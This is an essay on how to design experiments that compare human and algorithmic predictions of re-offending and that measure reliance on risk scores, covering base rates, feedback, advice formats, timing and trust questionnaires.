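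Before recruiting anyone, the experimenter should calculate the accuracy a person could get by giving the same answer to every case. With a 42% base rate, always answering "no" is right 58% of the time. Participants in the Pennsylvania study saw the algorithm's score and were right 57.6% of the time. Without the 58% baseline, a reader would probably take that result as modest evidence of skill.

These participants did distinguish between the two groups to some extent. They predicted re-arrest for 68% of the people who had a new arrest and 49% of those who did not, whereas someone guessing blindly would predict it equally often for both. But they predicted re-arrest far too often. Always answering "no" is correct 58% of the time, but no court would want that rule because it never identifies anyone who goes on to have a new arrest. Accuracy counts both kinds of mistake equally, and comparing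 participants with the constant "no" shows how much of the result comes from that equal weighting.

Probability forecasts need the same check. In a bail sample with a base rate of 32.3%, a forecast of 30% for everyone earns 0.51 for each defendant with the outcome and 0.91 for each defendant without it:

0.323 × 0.51 + 0.677 × 0.91 = 0.78

A participant who answers 50% for every case earns 0.75, whatever the base rate. In Green and Chen's 2021 experiment, the bail score raised participants' average from 0.72 to 0.75, which is only what they would have earned by answering 50% every time.

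Drawing equal numbers of people with and without the outcome, to remove the advantage of constant answers, makes the advice miscalibrated. Suppose a model is calibrated in a population with a 30% base rate, and the experimenter raises the rate in the sample to 50%. Of the sampled people with a score of 30%, half will have the outcome. Participants who trust the score will do badly because of the sampling, and it would be false to tell them that the model is calibrated. For most studies, it is better to keep the natural base rate and publish the constant-answer score next to the results.

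### Why the comparison came out differently in 2020

Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, suspected that Dressel and Farid had tested people under unusually favorable conditions. They ran new experiments in which 645 participants made 32,250 predictions. They used the same 1,000 Broward County defendants twice, asking one group of participants about any re-arrest and another about re-arrest for a violent crime. Two more datasets came from the Level of Service Inventory–Revised (LSI-R), a risk assessment that also covers matters such as employment and substance use.

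Within each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned participants to learn the true outcome after every answer or never to learn it. In the LSI-R experiments, they also randomly assigned participants to short descriptions like Dressel and Farid's or to longer ones with a sentence on each of the ten LSI-R risk factors. Participants chose a probability from a 30-point scale that left out exactly 50%, so that every answer could be converted into a "yes" or a "no". For Broward County, the share of correct answers was as follows:

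| | Any re-arrest (base rate 48%) | Violent re-arrest (base rate 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, no feedback | 62% | 60% |
| Participants, with feedback | 64% | 83% |
| COMPAS | 65% | 89% |
| The researchers' own model | 68% | 89% |
| Always "no" | 52% | 89% |

The column for any re-arrest reproduces Dressel and Farid's result, so their finding was not due to chance. The column for violent re-arrest shows how much it depended on the base rate. Participants without feedback were wrong in 40% of cases. Misses can account for at most 11 percentage points of that, so participants must have wrongly predicted violence for at least a third of the people with no violent arrest, even though the researchers had told them the base rate explicitly and repeatedly. People in these experiments seem to start out answering "yes" far too often for a rare outcome, a habit that does little harm to their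 accuracy when the true rate is close to half.

Feedback corrected much of this. Participants who learned the outcomes became less likely to predict re-arrest, and the 83% comes from only the last ten of their 50 answers, after most of the learning had taken place. Holsinger and colleagues had objected in 2018 that Dressel and Farid were in effect training their participants, giving them years of experience in a few minutes. Judges seldom find out what became of the people they released or sentenced. Experimenters who want participants to resemble judges in this respect should give no feedback, and those who do give it should report early and late answers separately.

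For violent re-arrest, COMPAS is no more accurate than predicting "no" for everyone, so these figures can't show that the algorithm has any predictive skill either. Lin and colleagues therefore also compared AUCs. Participants without feedback ranked people by risk less well than the existing tools did in all four datasets, including the one where their accuracy nearly matched COMPAS's.

This is compatible with the AUC of 0.71 that Dressel and Farid reported, because their figure measures how well a group ranks defendants, not how well its average member does. Dressel and Farid had only yes-or-no answers, so they ranked defendants by how many of the 20 participants had said "yes". Lin and colleagues calculated an AUC for each participant and averaged the results. Pooling answers cancels out individual errors, so a crowd can rank defendants as well as COMPAS even though its typical member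 can't.

Longer descriptions widened the gap between the model and the participants because they improved the model's ranking but barely helped the participants. The researchers measured what share of the actual re-offenders fell in the half of people each forecaster considered riskiest. A random half would contain 50%. In the LSI-R dataset with a 9% base rate, the participants' half contained 58%, the LSI-R's 74% and the researchers' own model's 80%. In the dataset with a 29% base rate, the figures were closer together, at 57%, 62% and 66%.

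The evidence on base rates is weaker than the evidence on feedback and description length, because researchers cannot randomly assign a base rate without changing the cases or the question. Violent re-arrest differs from any re-arrest in more than its frequency, and the two LSI-R datasets came from different states and different kinds of supervision. The conversion at 50% is another source of doubt. The Pennsylvania results suggest that real yes-or-no answers might have contained even more false alarms, which would strengthen the conclusion, at least for rare outcomes.

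Dressel and Farid's result therefore still holds when participants see few facts, get immediate feedback and predict an outcome that happens about half the time. It doesn't support their broad conclusion about algorithmic prediction. The 2021 Pennsylvania study also counts against that conclusion, since its participants did worse than the algorithm on every measure except the false negative rate, even when they could see the algorithm's score.

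### Which facts to show

The comparison with COMPAS attracted attention partly because participants saw only seven facts, while COMPAS collects answers to 137 questions. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, these include whether the defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of his friends take illegal drugs. Holsinger and colleagues point out, however, that relatively few of the changeable circumstances COMPAS asks about, such as friends and employment, enter its overall risk score. Dressel and Farid, who made the comparison, also found that age and the number of earlier convictions were enough to match COMPAS's accuracy, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018).

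A description that lists only risk factors also helps participants by telling them what matters, much as a checklist would, and research on violence prediction has found that checklists make human judgment more accurate. A real file mixes these facts with a victim's statement, the lawyers' arguments, family circumstances and much else that may have no bearing on risk. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that even their longer descriptions listed only relevant factors, and they ask future experimenters to add irrelevant and distracting material. That would make the task more realistic, but most datasets have no such material, so experimenters would have to invent it. Invented details have no true relation to the recorded outcome, so nobody could say whether participants were wrong to react to, for example, a made-up letter from the defendant's mother.

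For experiments on advice, it matters even more whether the algorithm and the participant know the same things. There are three possible arrangements:

- **The algorithm knows more.** Participants have a good reason to follow a score that surprises them, since it may reflect something they can't see. They need to be told this, or they may take the surprise for a mistake.
- **Both know the same.** A participant who departs from the score must be weighing the same facts differently, so the experimenter can study judgment alone.
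- **The participant knows more.** This is often a judge's position. Overriding the score can be entirely sensible, but the experimenter needs real cases in which the extra fact predicted the outcome.

Fogliato and colleagues chose the first arrangement. Their model used counts of past arrests for particular types of crime. They left these counts out to keep the case descriptions short, and they told participants in the instructions that the model had more information. To check the effect of the omission, they also tested models limited to the displayed facts. These were right 65% to 66% of the time, against 66% for the full model, so the hidden facts barely affected accuracy, though they did improve calibration. Any experimenter can run this check before recruiting participants, and a large gap would mean that people and the algorithm are not really doing the same task.

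A judge's best reason for ignoring a score is that she has information the model wasn't given. Participants in the first two arrangements have no such information. If an experiment of this kind finds that people lose accuracy whenever they override the algorithm, the finding applies only to overrides made without extra information.

Privacy also limits how much detail a case description can include. An exact age, a charge and a full criminal record can together identify a real person, especially where anyone can search court records online. The experimenter can round the age, leave out the county, or use only profiles that several people in the data share. The last option protects defendants best, but it removes people with long records and rare charges from the sample. The model has the fewest similar past cases to draw on for these people, and human judgment might add the most, so results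 from the remaining cases may make the algorithm look more dependable than it is.

### Showing race and gender

Leaving race out of a description doesn't make error rates equal for Black and white defendants. Dressel and Farid's participants who saw no race still wrongly predicted re-offending for 46.7% of the Black defendants without a new arrest and 31.1% of the white ones. They failed to predict it for 31.1% of the Black defendants with a new arrest and 42.7% of the white ones. *Algorithmic fairness* summarises ProPublica's similar complaint about COMPAS, that Black defendants who did not re-offend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be wrongly classed as higher risk. In these data, the groups differ in age, criminal record and base rate, which is 57% for Black defendants and 37% for white defendants. A forecaster who relies on the record alone will tend to reproduce the difference.

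Researchers must separately decide whether the algorithm uses race. Fogliato and colleagues included race in their model because versions without it overestimated the risk of white offenders relative to Black offenders. They also showed race to participants. If they had withheld it, racial differences in how participants responded to the score would have been harder to interpret, because the score would have contained information about race that the description did not.

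In *Do I Look Like a Criminal?*, Mallari, Inkpen and colleagues (2020) questioned Dressel and Farid's finding that race made no difference to participants, suspecting that participants might have overlooked one word in a block of text. After replicating the version without race, they recruited 1,600 people and randomly assigned them to see no race, a race label, a photo, or both the label and a photo. The dataset has no photos of the defendants, so the researchers matched each defendant with a face of the same race and gender and a similar age from a research collection, and told participants this only afterwards. They also dropped the feedback.

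Participants predicted re-offending for 54.7% of defendants with no race shown, 55.1% with the race label, 54.8% with the photo and 53.1% with both. Showing both lowered the predictions for Black defendants only among female participants, who predicted re-offending for 63.3% of Black defendants with no race shown and 59.2% with both. Mallari and colleagues had expected racial cues to raise the predictions for Black defendants.

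The Black and white defendants in this experiment differed in their records as well as their race, so the researchers ran a second experiment. Another 1,600 people judged each of 20 profiles three times, once as a Black defendant, once as a white defendant and once with race omitted. The repeats were mixed in with the other profiles, so many participants probably didn't notice them. Participants predicted re-offending for 54.0% of profiles presented as Black and 55.0% of the same profiles presented as white. The rate was lowest, at 53.4%, when race was omitted. In the first experiment, by contrast, defendants whose race was omitted had received harsher predictions than those with both cues.

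Mallari and colleagues suggest that seeing photos in neighbouring cases may have caused the reversal by making participants think of everyone as a person, or that the "Image Unavailable" icon that replaced the missing photo may itself have affected them. Either way, the effect of showing no race depends on what else participants see, so it is not a neutral baseline.

These effects are small, and the first experiment's p-values overstate the evidence for them. Its test statistic is close to what one would get by treating all 80,000 answers as independent, but each person gave 50 of them, and some people say "yes" more readily than others. The second experiment gives better evidence because it compares each person's answers about the same profile, but the difference it found is only one percentage point. Race may affect real judgments more than these experiments show, because participants who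 notice that a study is about race may correct for it, and a photo on a screen is a poor substitute for a person in a courtroom.

Only 197 of Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants were women, too few to detect modest gender effects, so Mallari and colleagues drew 800 men and 800 women for their second experiment. The equal split allows a fair comparison between the sexes, but averages over the whole sample no longer represent defendants in Broward County.

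### How many of the algorithm's errors to include

When participants see the algorithm's advice, the choice of cases also determines how often they see it err. The Pennsylvania model was right about 66% of the time. If each participant gets 25 cases at random, they will see between eight and nine errors on average, but individual participants could easily see as few as four or as many as 13. The algorithm would then be right 84% of the time for one participant and 48% of the time for another, even though both had read the same description of it. Fogliato and colleagues drew some of their sets at random and held the algorithm's accuracy near 67% in others, which means about eight errors in 25 cases.

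The kinds of errors participants see need as much attention as the number. Their model predicted re-arrest for only 29.5% of the offenders shown, though 42% had a new arrest. Together with an accuracy of 66%, this implies roughly two misses for every false alarm. A participant who judged 25 random cases would see about six defendants wrongly predicted not to be re-arrested and three wrongly predicted to be re-arrested. Three false alarms per participant provide very little data for a study of whether such errors lead people to detain harmless defendants.

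Experimenters can include more of the algorithm's errors to get a better test, but the advice then becomes worse than what a court would get from the algorithm. If half of the yes-or-no predictions are wrong, participants have no reason to follow them, and telling participants that the algorithm is 66% accurate deceives them. If the study gives feedback, they will probably notice that the accuracy is lower than stated.

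Feedback also determines whether the order of the algorithm's errors can matter. Because of a technical fault, some participants in the Pennsylvania study saw all of the algorithm's correct predictions before any of its wrong ones. Fogliato and colleagues found no effect on reliance or reported trust, but participants had stopped learning the outcomes by then, so they couldn't directly tell that the correct predictions had come first. Earlier work by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, which Fogliato and colleagues cite, is more informative because order made no difference even with feedback. Randomizing the order separately for each participant takes almost no effort and prevents a run of early errors from affecting everyone in the same way.

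Random cases have another drawback, which is that people and algorithms mostly agree. Dressel and Farid's participants agreed with COMPAS on 69.2% of the 1,000 defendants. When two yes-or-no predictions differ, exactly one of them is right, so this figure and the two accuracy rates (67.0% for the majority view and 65.2% for COMPAS) are enough to reconstruct the overlap:

| | COMPAS right | COMPAS wrong |
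|---|---|---|
| Participants' majority right | 507 | 163 |
| Participants' majority wrong | 145 | 185 |

In a random set of 25 such cases, a participant who thinks like the majority would disagree with COMPAS about eight times, and COMPAS would be right in about four of those. Any claim about whether she accepts correct advice when her own judgment is wrong depends on those few cases.

Selecting cases on which people and the algorithm disagree gives far more evidence per participant. The experimenter can find them by first asking a separate group to judge the cases without advice. But the algorithm will then contradict participants most of the time, and they may come to trust it less than they would in ordinary use. A set of only disagreements also leaves out the 185 defendants about whom both were wrong. In those cases, the advice would confirm a participant's mistaken first answer and could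 do harm by making the participant surer of it.

A mixture is usually the best compromise. Suppose disagreements make up 31% of all cases and the experimenter raises them to 60% of those shown. To estimate an average for ordinary cases, she gives each disagreement a weight of about 0.5 (31/60) and each agreement a weight of about 1.7 (69/40). This corrects for how often each kind of case appears, but not for any change in how participants treat the advice after seeing so much they disagree with. It is therefore worth giving a smaller group a purely random set of cases and comparing the results.

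## Designing the algorithm's advice and when it appears

Once the cases are ready, the experimenter has to decide what advice participants will see and when. Two teams can use the same defendants and equally accurate models and still report very different levels of reliance if one shows "45%" beside the defendant's description and the other shows "will not re-offend" after the participant has answered.

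### Real, rebuilt and simulated models

Experimenters can show the scores that a tool already in use gave the defendants, train their own model on similar records, or write the advice themselves and attribute it to an algorithm.

Experimenters have to know what the scores they show participants mean, which can rule out a working tool's scores even though they seem the most realistic choice. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, had COMPAS scores for their defendants but decided not to show them, because the formula is secret and they couldn't tell exactly what the scores predict. Instead, they trained a simple model on ProPublica's Broward County data to predict the same event they asked participants about, a new crime within two years. The model was right 68% of the time, close to COMPAS, and they could truthfully tell participants so.

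Simulated advice is also common, and Raees and Papangelis count it in seven of their 22 studies. It gives the experimenter more control. A real model gives high scores to people with long records, so a participant who makes a high estimate may be following the score or just reading the record. An experimenter who invents the scores can show 30% to some participants and 60% to others for the same defendant, and any systematic difference in their answers must come from the score. She can't honestly describe such scores as calibrated, though. A compromise is to train two real models of similar accuracy and show each participant one model's prediction, chosen at random. Fogliato and colleagues trained four models with similar performance before choosing one, so the extra work is modest. But the two predictions will often be close, which leaves little difference to study.

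Simulated errors can also be unrealistically easy to notice. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), participants looked at photos of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was low in them. The "AI" was a set of prepared answers that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When wrong, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Participants could notice such an error by looking at the photo and seeing, for example, rice that the AI had missed. A defendant's description doesn't reveal whether he will later be arrested, so catching errors in the meal task is weak evidence that people can catch them in risk assessments.

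Experimenters must also decide whether to state the model's accuracy, which could raise or lower reliance. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, reason that a high accuracy rate should encourage reliance, but that any rate below 100% also draws attention to the algorithm's errors, especially when people have to answer for their decisions. Stating the accuracy is still usually better than leaving participants to guess, because their guesses will differ in ways the experimenter can't see.

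### A bail experiment with yes-or-no advice

Grgić-Hlača and colleagues used 50 of Dressel and Farid's 1,000 defendants, 24 of whom had re-offended. Their model predicted re-offending for 16. (They give 18 in the text of their paper, but the counts of participants' answers work out at 16.) Three quarters of the model's errors were failures to predict re-offending.

The 103 participants came from Prolific, an online recruitment platform, and most had served on a jury. They received £2, with no bonus for accuracy. For each defendant, they read a short description, predicted whether he would commit another crime within two years and rated their confidence. The screen then showed whether the program predicted that he would, along with a reminder that it was right for 68% of defendants. Participants answered both questions again, with their first answer still visible.

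Participants changed 390 of 5,150 predictions, or 7.6%. Their accuracy rose from 60.2% to 61.6%, still well short of the model's. The 7.6% understates the advice's influence, because most first answers already matched it. In the 1,458 cases of disagreement, participants switched to the advice 340 times, or 23%. In the other 50 changes, they moved away from advice they had first agreed with.

The researchers also concluded that advice has a stronger effect when it predicts no re-offending, since 260 of the changes were in that direction and only 130 in the other. But their counts support a different explanation. Participants began by predicting re-offending in 48% of their answers, while the model predicted it for 32% of the defendants. Lenient advice therefore contradicted them far more often than harsh advice did:

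| | Model predicted no re-offending | Model predicted re-offending |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that disagreed with the model | 1,149 | 309 |
| Share of these that switched to the advice | 18–23% | 26–42% |

The shares are ranges because the published totals don't determine them exactly. When participants disagreed with the model, they were, if anything, more likely to yield to harsh advice than to lenient advice. The harsh advice concerned only 16 defendants, so this difference may come from those particular cases. But the original claim that people are more receptive to lenient advice doesn't follow from the data.

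Grgić-Hlača and colleagues then tried to make the advice more effective, using a new group of 20 people for each variation. Some groups learned the true outcome after every case. Some of these groups began with advice that was mostly correct, mostly incorrect, mostly lenient or mostly harsh. None of these variations detectably affected how often participants changed their answers.

Offering other groups a bonus for correct predictions made no difference to how often they changed their answers. A heavier penalty for false alarms lowered the share of first answers that predicted re-offending by 6.8 percentage points, and a heavier penalty for misses raised it by 10.9 points, but neither penalty affected how participants responded to advice. Participants changed their answers more often only when the researchers paid them for agreeing with the model. The rate rose from 7.6% to 13.8% under one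 such scheme and to 15.5% under a stricter one.

Even this increase is hard to interpret, because the milder scheme gave participants more reason to depart from the model's advice than a simple bonus for accuracy would have. Agreeing with the model earned 10 pence whatever the outcome, a correct departure earned 50 pence and an incorrect one cost 20 pence. If p is the chance that the model is wrong, departing from its advice pays better when 0.5p − 0.2(1 − p) is greater than 0.1, or when p is above 43%. With a simple bonus for accuracy, the threshold is 50%. The researchers counted changes in both directions, so some of the extra changes may have been gambles against the model.

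The groups were also too small to rule out moderate effects. In the bonus groups, the margin of error was almost 4 percentage points, so rewarding accuracy could have raised the rate of changed answers from 7.6% to 10% without the researchers detecting it. The feedback groups were the same size.

### Percentages, bands, labels and recommendations

The same prediction can look reassuring or alarming depending on its format. Suppose a model puts a defendant's risk of re-arrest at 45%, in a population where 42% are re-arrested:

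| Format | What participants might see | What they have to work out or guess |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 45% | Whether 45% is high, and what to do about it |
| Risk band | Medium risk | How large the risk is |
| Yes-or-no label | Will not be re-arrested | How close the prediction was |
| Recommended action | Release with supervision | The risk, and how the tool weighs it against liberty |

Early experiments on re-offending presented the algorithm's advice in different forms. Fogliato and colleagues note that Green and Chen showed participants a percentage, Vaccaro and Waldo (2019) a banded score, and Grgić-Hlača and colleagues a label.

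Labels that predict re-arrest only when the score is above 50% can make a well-calibrated model seem to underpredict it. The Pennsylvania model's average score was 42%, the same as the actual re-arrest rate, but only 29.5% of offenders scored above 50%. Participants who saw labels would therefore have seen re-arrest predicted much less often than it happened. This will usually occur when the outcome happens in fewer than half of cases and the model separates cases only moderately well. If an experiment finds that labels make people more lenient, the 50% cut-off may be the reason.

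The format of the advice also affects whether an analyst can recognise reliance. In the Pennsylvania study, participants in the sequential group saw only a percentage. They changed 10.2% of their yes-or-no answers, but their agreement with the label implied by the score rose only from 61.7% to 65.4%. Each change either creates or ends an agreement, so about a third of the changes must have gone against the implied label. In the bail experiment, where participants saw the label itself, 13% of the changes went against it.

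Fogliato and colleagues think the difference in format is the likely reason. Many of their participants predicted re-arrest at risks well below 50%, which supports this explanation. Someone who switches from "no" to "yes" because a score of 45% seems alarmingly high has followed the advice as she understood it, but the analyst will record a move away from it. The two experiments also used different defendants, platforms and payments, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it is safer to give advice in the same form as the answer, as a percentage if participants estimate probabilities and as a label if they predict yes or no.

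A recommended action can influence a decision even if it adds nothing to what the judge knows about the risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), real bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright separates this effect from that of the prediction. The results fit the idea that a recommendation reduces judges' liability for mistakes. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the tool's advice can point to it, but a judge who went against it may have to defend the decision alone.

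Online participants don't face that kind of blame, so a weak response to the word "release" among them doesn't show that judges would respond weakly too. Experiments on recommendations also need one group that sees only the score and another that sees both the score and the recommendation. Otherwise, experimenters can't tell which of the two changed the decisions.

### Advice before or after a first answer

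A sequential design records each participant's answer before they see the advice. Several measures of reliance require this first answer, which helps explain why 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used one. Four used a concurrent design, some of them alongside a sequential one.

But a judge who receives the score with the file doesn't commit to an answer first, and committing first could change how people use advice. People tend to start from a number they have been given and adjust it too little, which psychologists call *anchoring*. Participants who see the score at the outset may therefore stay close to it, while those who have already answered may hold on to their own estimate. Both tendencies should leave final answers closer to the score in a concurrent design than in one that asks for an answer first.

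Fogliato and colleagues found the opposite in Pennsylvania, where they had randomly assigned participants to the two designs:

| | Average distance from the score |
|---|---|
| Sequential group, first estimate | 18.8 points |
| Sequential group, final estimate | 13.3 points |
| Concurrent group, only estimate | 16.1 points |

Because assignment was random, the sequential group's first estimates show roughly what the concurrent group would have estimated without a score. Compared with those first estimates, estimates made with the score were 2.7 points closer to it in the concurrent group and 5.5 points closer in the sequential group. The sequential design therefore produced an effect about twice as large, with the same score and the same kind of cases.

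The extra movement did not make participants more accurate. Their yes-or-no answers were right 57.6% of the time in the sequential group and 57.4% in the concurrent group. In both groups, 34.6% of answers differed from the algorithm's implied label.

Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people want to show they are doing the work themselves. Participants who had already given their own estimate could accept the score comfortably, while those who saw it immediately may have moved away from it to avoid looking as if they had copied. They also suggest that participants who answered first noticed how close the score was to their own estimate and came to trust it more, but these participants did not report significantly more trust. The second question itself may also have caused some of the movement. When an experimenter shows someone a number and immediately asks whether she wants to revise her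 answer, she may assume that she is supposed to. Movement caused this way would be an artefact of the experiment rather than evidence of how people treat advice.

Another group that answered twice without seeing a score would show how much people revise on second thoughts alone. It wouldn't show whether participants felt pressure to move towards the score. To test that, the experimenter could tell some participants that most people keep their first answer, provided this is true.

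Other evidence on timing is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues report that in another 2019 experiment by Green and Chen, participants who answered before seeing the advice made better predictions. In Joaquin's (2023) master's thesis on financial decisions, participants who received algorithmic advice before deciding underreacted less to new information than those who received it after a first answer. This is consistent with people holding on to an answer once they have given it.

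The nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues is the main evidence here that making people think first reduces over-reliance. They analysed data from 199 Mechanical Turk participants and compared two groups of designs. The ordinary designs showed the AI's suggestion immediately with an explanation, and one of them also showed the AI's confidence when it was low. The others used *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts people before they can accept a suggestion automatically. Depending on the design, participants had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to request it.

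When the AI was wrong, participants chose the same wrong ingredient to remove 64% of the time in the ordinary designs and 48% of the time in the forcing designs. They chose the right ingredient 8% of the time in the ordinary designs and 27% in the forcing designs. People with no AI chose it 49% of the time, so even in the forcing designs, participants did much worse with bad advice than with none. For the full decision, which also required choosing the best replacement, over-reliance was 30% in the ordinary designs and 26% in the forcing designs, a difference that was not statistically significant.

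These results are weaker evidence about asking for a first answer than they seem, because the main comparison pools all three forcing designs and the answer-first design did not differ significantly from the other two. Forcing may also have made participants reject some good advice. Across all questions, they identified the right ingredient 57% of the time in the forcing designs and 56% in the ordinary ones. Since the AI was wrong in a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that when the AI was correct, participants were right about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. These rough figures suggest that forcing made participants more sceptical of the AI in general, with little net effect on how often they were right.

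The nutrition and Pennsylvania results can both be true. Buçinca and colleagues counted how often people accepted wrong advice, while Fogliato and colleagues measured how close people's answers came to all the advice, good and bad. The tasks also differed in how well people could judge the advice. In the nutrition task, people could find the main source of carbohydrates on their own half the time, so thinking first gave them a sound reason to reject a bad suggestion. The Pennsylvania participants knew nothing that the model didn't, so thinking harder could not help them identify which offenders it had misjudged. Perhaps answering first protects people from bad advice only when they can check it. Neither team varied how easy the advice was to check, so this remains a guess.

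The sequential design is better for studying how individuals combine their own view with a score, despite its side effects. A concurrent design is closer to practice in a court where the score arrives with the file, but it needs a separate group that never sees the score. An experimenter who can run all three groups can measure the effect of asking for participants' own judgment before showing them the score.

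### Explanations and displayed uncertainty

Designers often add an explanation to a score, for example that three missed court dates raised it. They hope that users will notice poor reasoning and reject the advice, but this requires users to make the effort to examine each explanation. Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier evidence that people treat the presence of an explanation as a general sign of competence and rely on the AI more, even when the AI is wrong. Their own experiment can't measure this effect, because every design with AI advice included an explanation. It did include a small test of displaying uncertainty. One of the ordinary designs also showed the AI's confidence, and participants performed no differently with it.

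Raees and Papangelis, whose search ran to December 2025, reach a similar conclusion. They list no effect on appropriate reliance for explanations that show similar examples or list the most important features, or for displayed uncertainty. They list positive effects for cognitive forcing, second opinions and a type of explanation they call deductive. All of these findings rest on very few experiments, with four studies for the first two types of explanation and one for displayed uncertainty. Researchers haven't shown that those two types of explanation or displayed uncertainty reliably help, but they haven't ruled it out.

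Experiments on explanations also need to control whether the explanation is correct. Raees and Papangelis describe work by Morrison and colleagues on cases where the advice is correct but the explanation is wrong, or the reverse. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a defendant will miss court, but the explanation displayed is an old conviction that hardly affected the score. A careful participant may reasonably reject the advice, and an experimenter who records only whether participants followed the advice will count that rejection as an error.

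A risk score involves uncertainty about the outcome and uncertainty about the score itself. A score of 50% conveys the first kind, but it doesn't show how reliable the 50% is, which depends on whether the developers had data on thousands of similar defendants or only a dozen. A range such as "30% to 70%" conveys the second kind. A yes-or-no label conveys neither, so adding a confidence level to a label gives participants much more new information than adding one to a percentage.

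Participants may also recognise some difficult cases without help. In the bail experiment, they departed from the advice more often for defendants whose COMPAS scores were near the middle of the scale, although participants never saw those scores. A display that only marks such cases as uncertain would partly repeat what participants could already tell from the description.

### Warnings about the tool's limits

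A court can also require a general warning. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court required that judges receive warnings before using an algorithmic risk assessment in sentencing. Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021), in *Machine advice with a warning about machine limitations*, tested such a warning on 878 American lay participants with jury experience, using 50 past cases with known outcomes. The participants decided whether to grant bail rather than making the sentencing decisions that the ruling concerned.

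According to a summary by the research network Max Planck Law, the warnings changed participants' estimates of the likelihood of re-offending and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Participants did not get better at identifying the defendants who went on to re-offend. Putting the warning into plain language and stating the model's low accuracy made essentially no difference. One version of the experiment dropped the first answer, in case people were defending a decision they had already made, but the warnings still had no effect on bail decisions. Including more defendants who had committed violent crimes did not change the results either.

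The warnings had a clearer effect only when the researchers combined feedback, payment for accuracy and strong graphics. Participants then followed the advice less, but the drop was greater when the advice was closer to the truth. A general warning might fail to improve decisions because people learn from it that some scores are wrong but not which ones, so they have a reason to discount all the advice.

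Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, designed an algorithm that aims to advise only when its advice is likely to benefit the user, and tested it in a large experiment. Anyone who adapts this design for risk scores has to decide what to tell participants about the cases without advice. If participants know that the algorithm withholds advice when it predicts they will do well alone, the absence of advice suggests that their first impression is right, which is itself a form of advice. The experimenter also needs to compare results over all the cases, including those without advice. Otherwise, she will measure reliance only in the cases that the algorithm selected.

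## Measuring trust by questionnaire

It is easy to ask people whether they trust a risk score, and most researchers ask something similar. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected ratings alongside their behavioural measures. Eight asked participants how confident they were in their decisions, five used a trust-in-automation measure and four asked participants to rate their perceived trust. Others asked whether the advice was useful or easy to understand.

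### Scales and single questions

Psychologists usually measure an attitude by asking several questions about it and averaging the answers. A widely used scale of trust in automation, published by Jian, Bisantz and Drury in 2000, has 12 statements that respondents rate from 1 to 7. Some express trust, such as "The system is reliable", and others distrust, such as "I am wary of the system". The researcher reverses the ratings of the distrust statements before averaging.

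Many experimenters use one question for each attitude instead. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, asked people on Mechanical Turk to rate predictions of loan repayment on five-point scales:

| Attitude | Question | What the researcher still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived accuracy | "What are the chances the model got its prediction right?" | Whether the participant thinks she would do better |
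| Perceived fairness | "Do you think the model's prediction is fair?" | What she means by fair |
| Understanding | "Is the model's prediction understandable?" | Whether she could say what drove it |
| Willingness to use | "Would you trust the model to decide who gets a loan in real life?" | Whether she would take its advice |

The last question is about letting the model decide. A loan officer could answer "no" because he thinks a person should have the final say, and still follow the model's advice on every application.

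To validate a scale, researchers first check that people who agree with one statement tend to agree with the others. They often use factor analysis, which groups statements by how strongly the answers correlate, to see whether the scale measures one attitude or several. Correlated answers don't show that the scale measures trust in a risk score, because answers to 12 rewordings of "I like computers" would also correlate strongly. Researchers therefore also check that scores differ when trust should differ. For example, people who have used a system that is right 90% of the time should report more trust than people whose system was right 60% of the time.

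The main advantage of a scale is that averaging reduces noise. The *reliability* of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between people. If any two of k similar statements correlate at r, the reliability of their average is:

reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the average correlation between questions is r = 0.4, one question has a reliability of 0.40 and 12 together have a reliability of 0.89. Low reliability also weakens the measured correlation between trust and behaviour. If the true correlation between trust and the influence of advice is 0.4, and influence is measured perfectly, the expected correlation is 0.4 × √0.89, or 0.38, with all 12 questions, but only 0.4 × √0.40, or 0.25, with one. *Law Enforcement and Legal Professionals' Trust in Algorithms* (Kennedy, Tiede and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found surprisingly little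 correlation between people's stated trust in computer systems and their use of them. Where such research relies on one or two questions, measurement error may partly explain the low correlation.

Researchers often alter scales to suit their experiment. Statements about a system's "integrity" or the "security" it provides make little sense for a percentage beside a defendant's description, so researchers can reasonably drop or reword them. But the original validation doesn't cover the altered scale, and scores from the two versions can't be compared. Researchers should publish the exact wording and check again how the answers correlate. They shouldn't use the name of a validated scale for a single question such as "Do you trust the tool?" Sometimes a paper leaves out the wording of a question. In the Pennsylvania study, Fogliato and colleagues published their questions about confidence, accuracy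 and revised answers, but the list doesn't include the question behind their figures for trust.

### Identical predictions, different ratings

Mok and colleagues tested whether people judge a prediction differently when they think an algorithm made it. All 179 participants saw the same ten loan applicants, with predictions attributed to either a "credit analyst" or a "statistical model". Six predictions were right, and the other four were wrong because they said an applicant would default who had in fact repaid. Some participants saw these errors split equally between men and women, while others saw only women affected. Participants guessed whether each prediction was right, learned the outcome and then gave their other ratings.

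Participants rated the model as less accurate, less fair and less understandable than the analyst, although the predictions were identical. The difference appeared as soon as they had seen one mistake, and it grew when the mistakes were biased against women. They rated the unbiased model about the same as the biased analyst.

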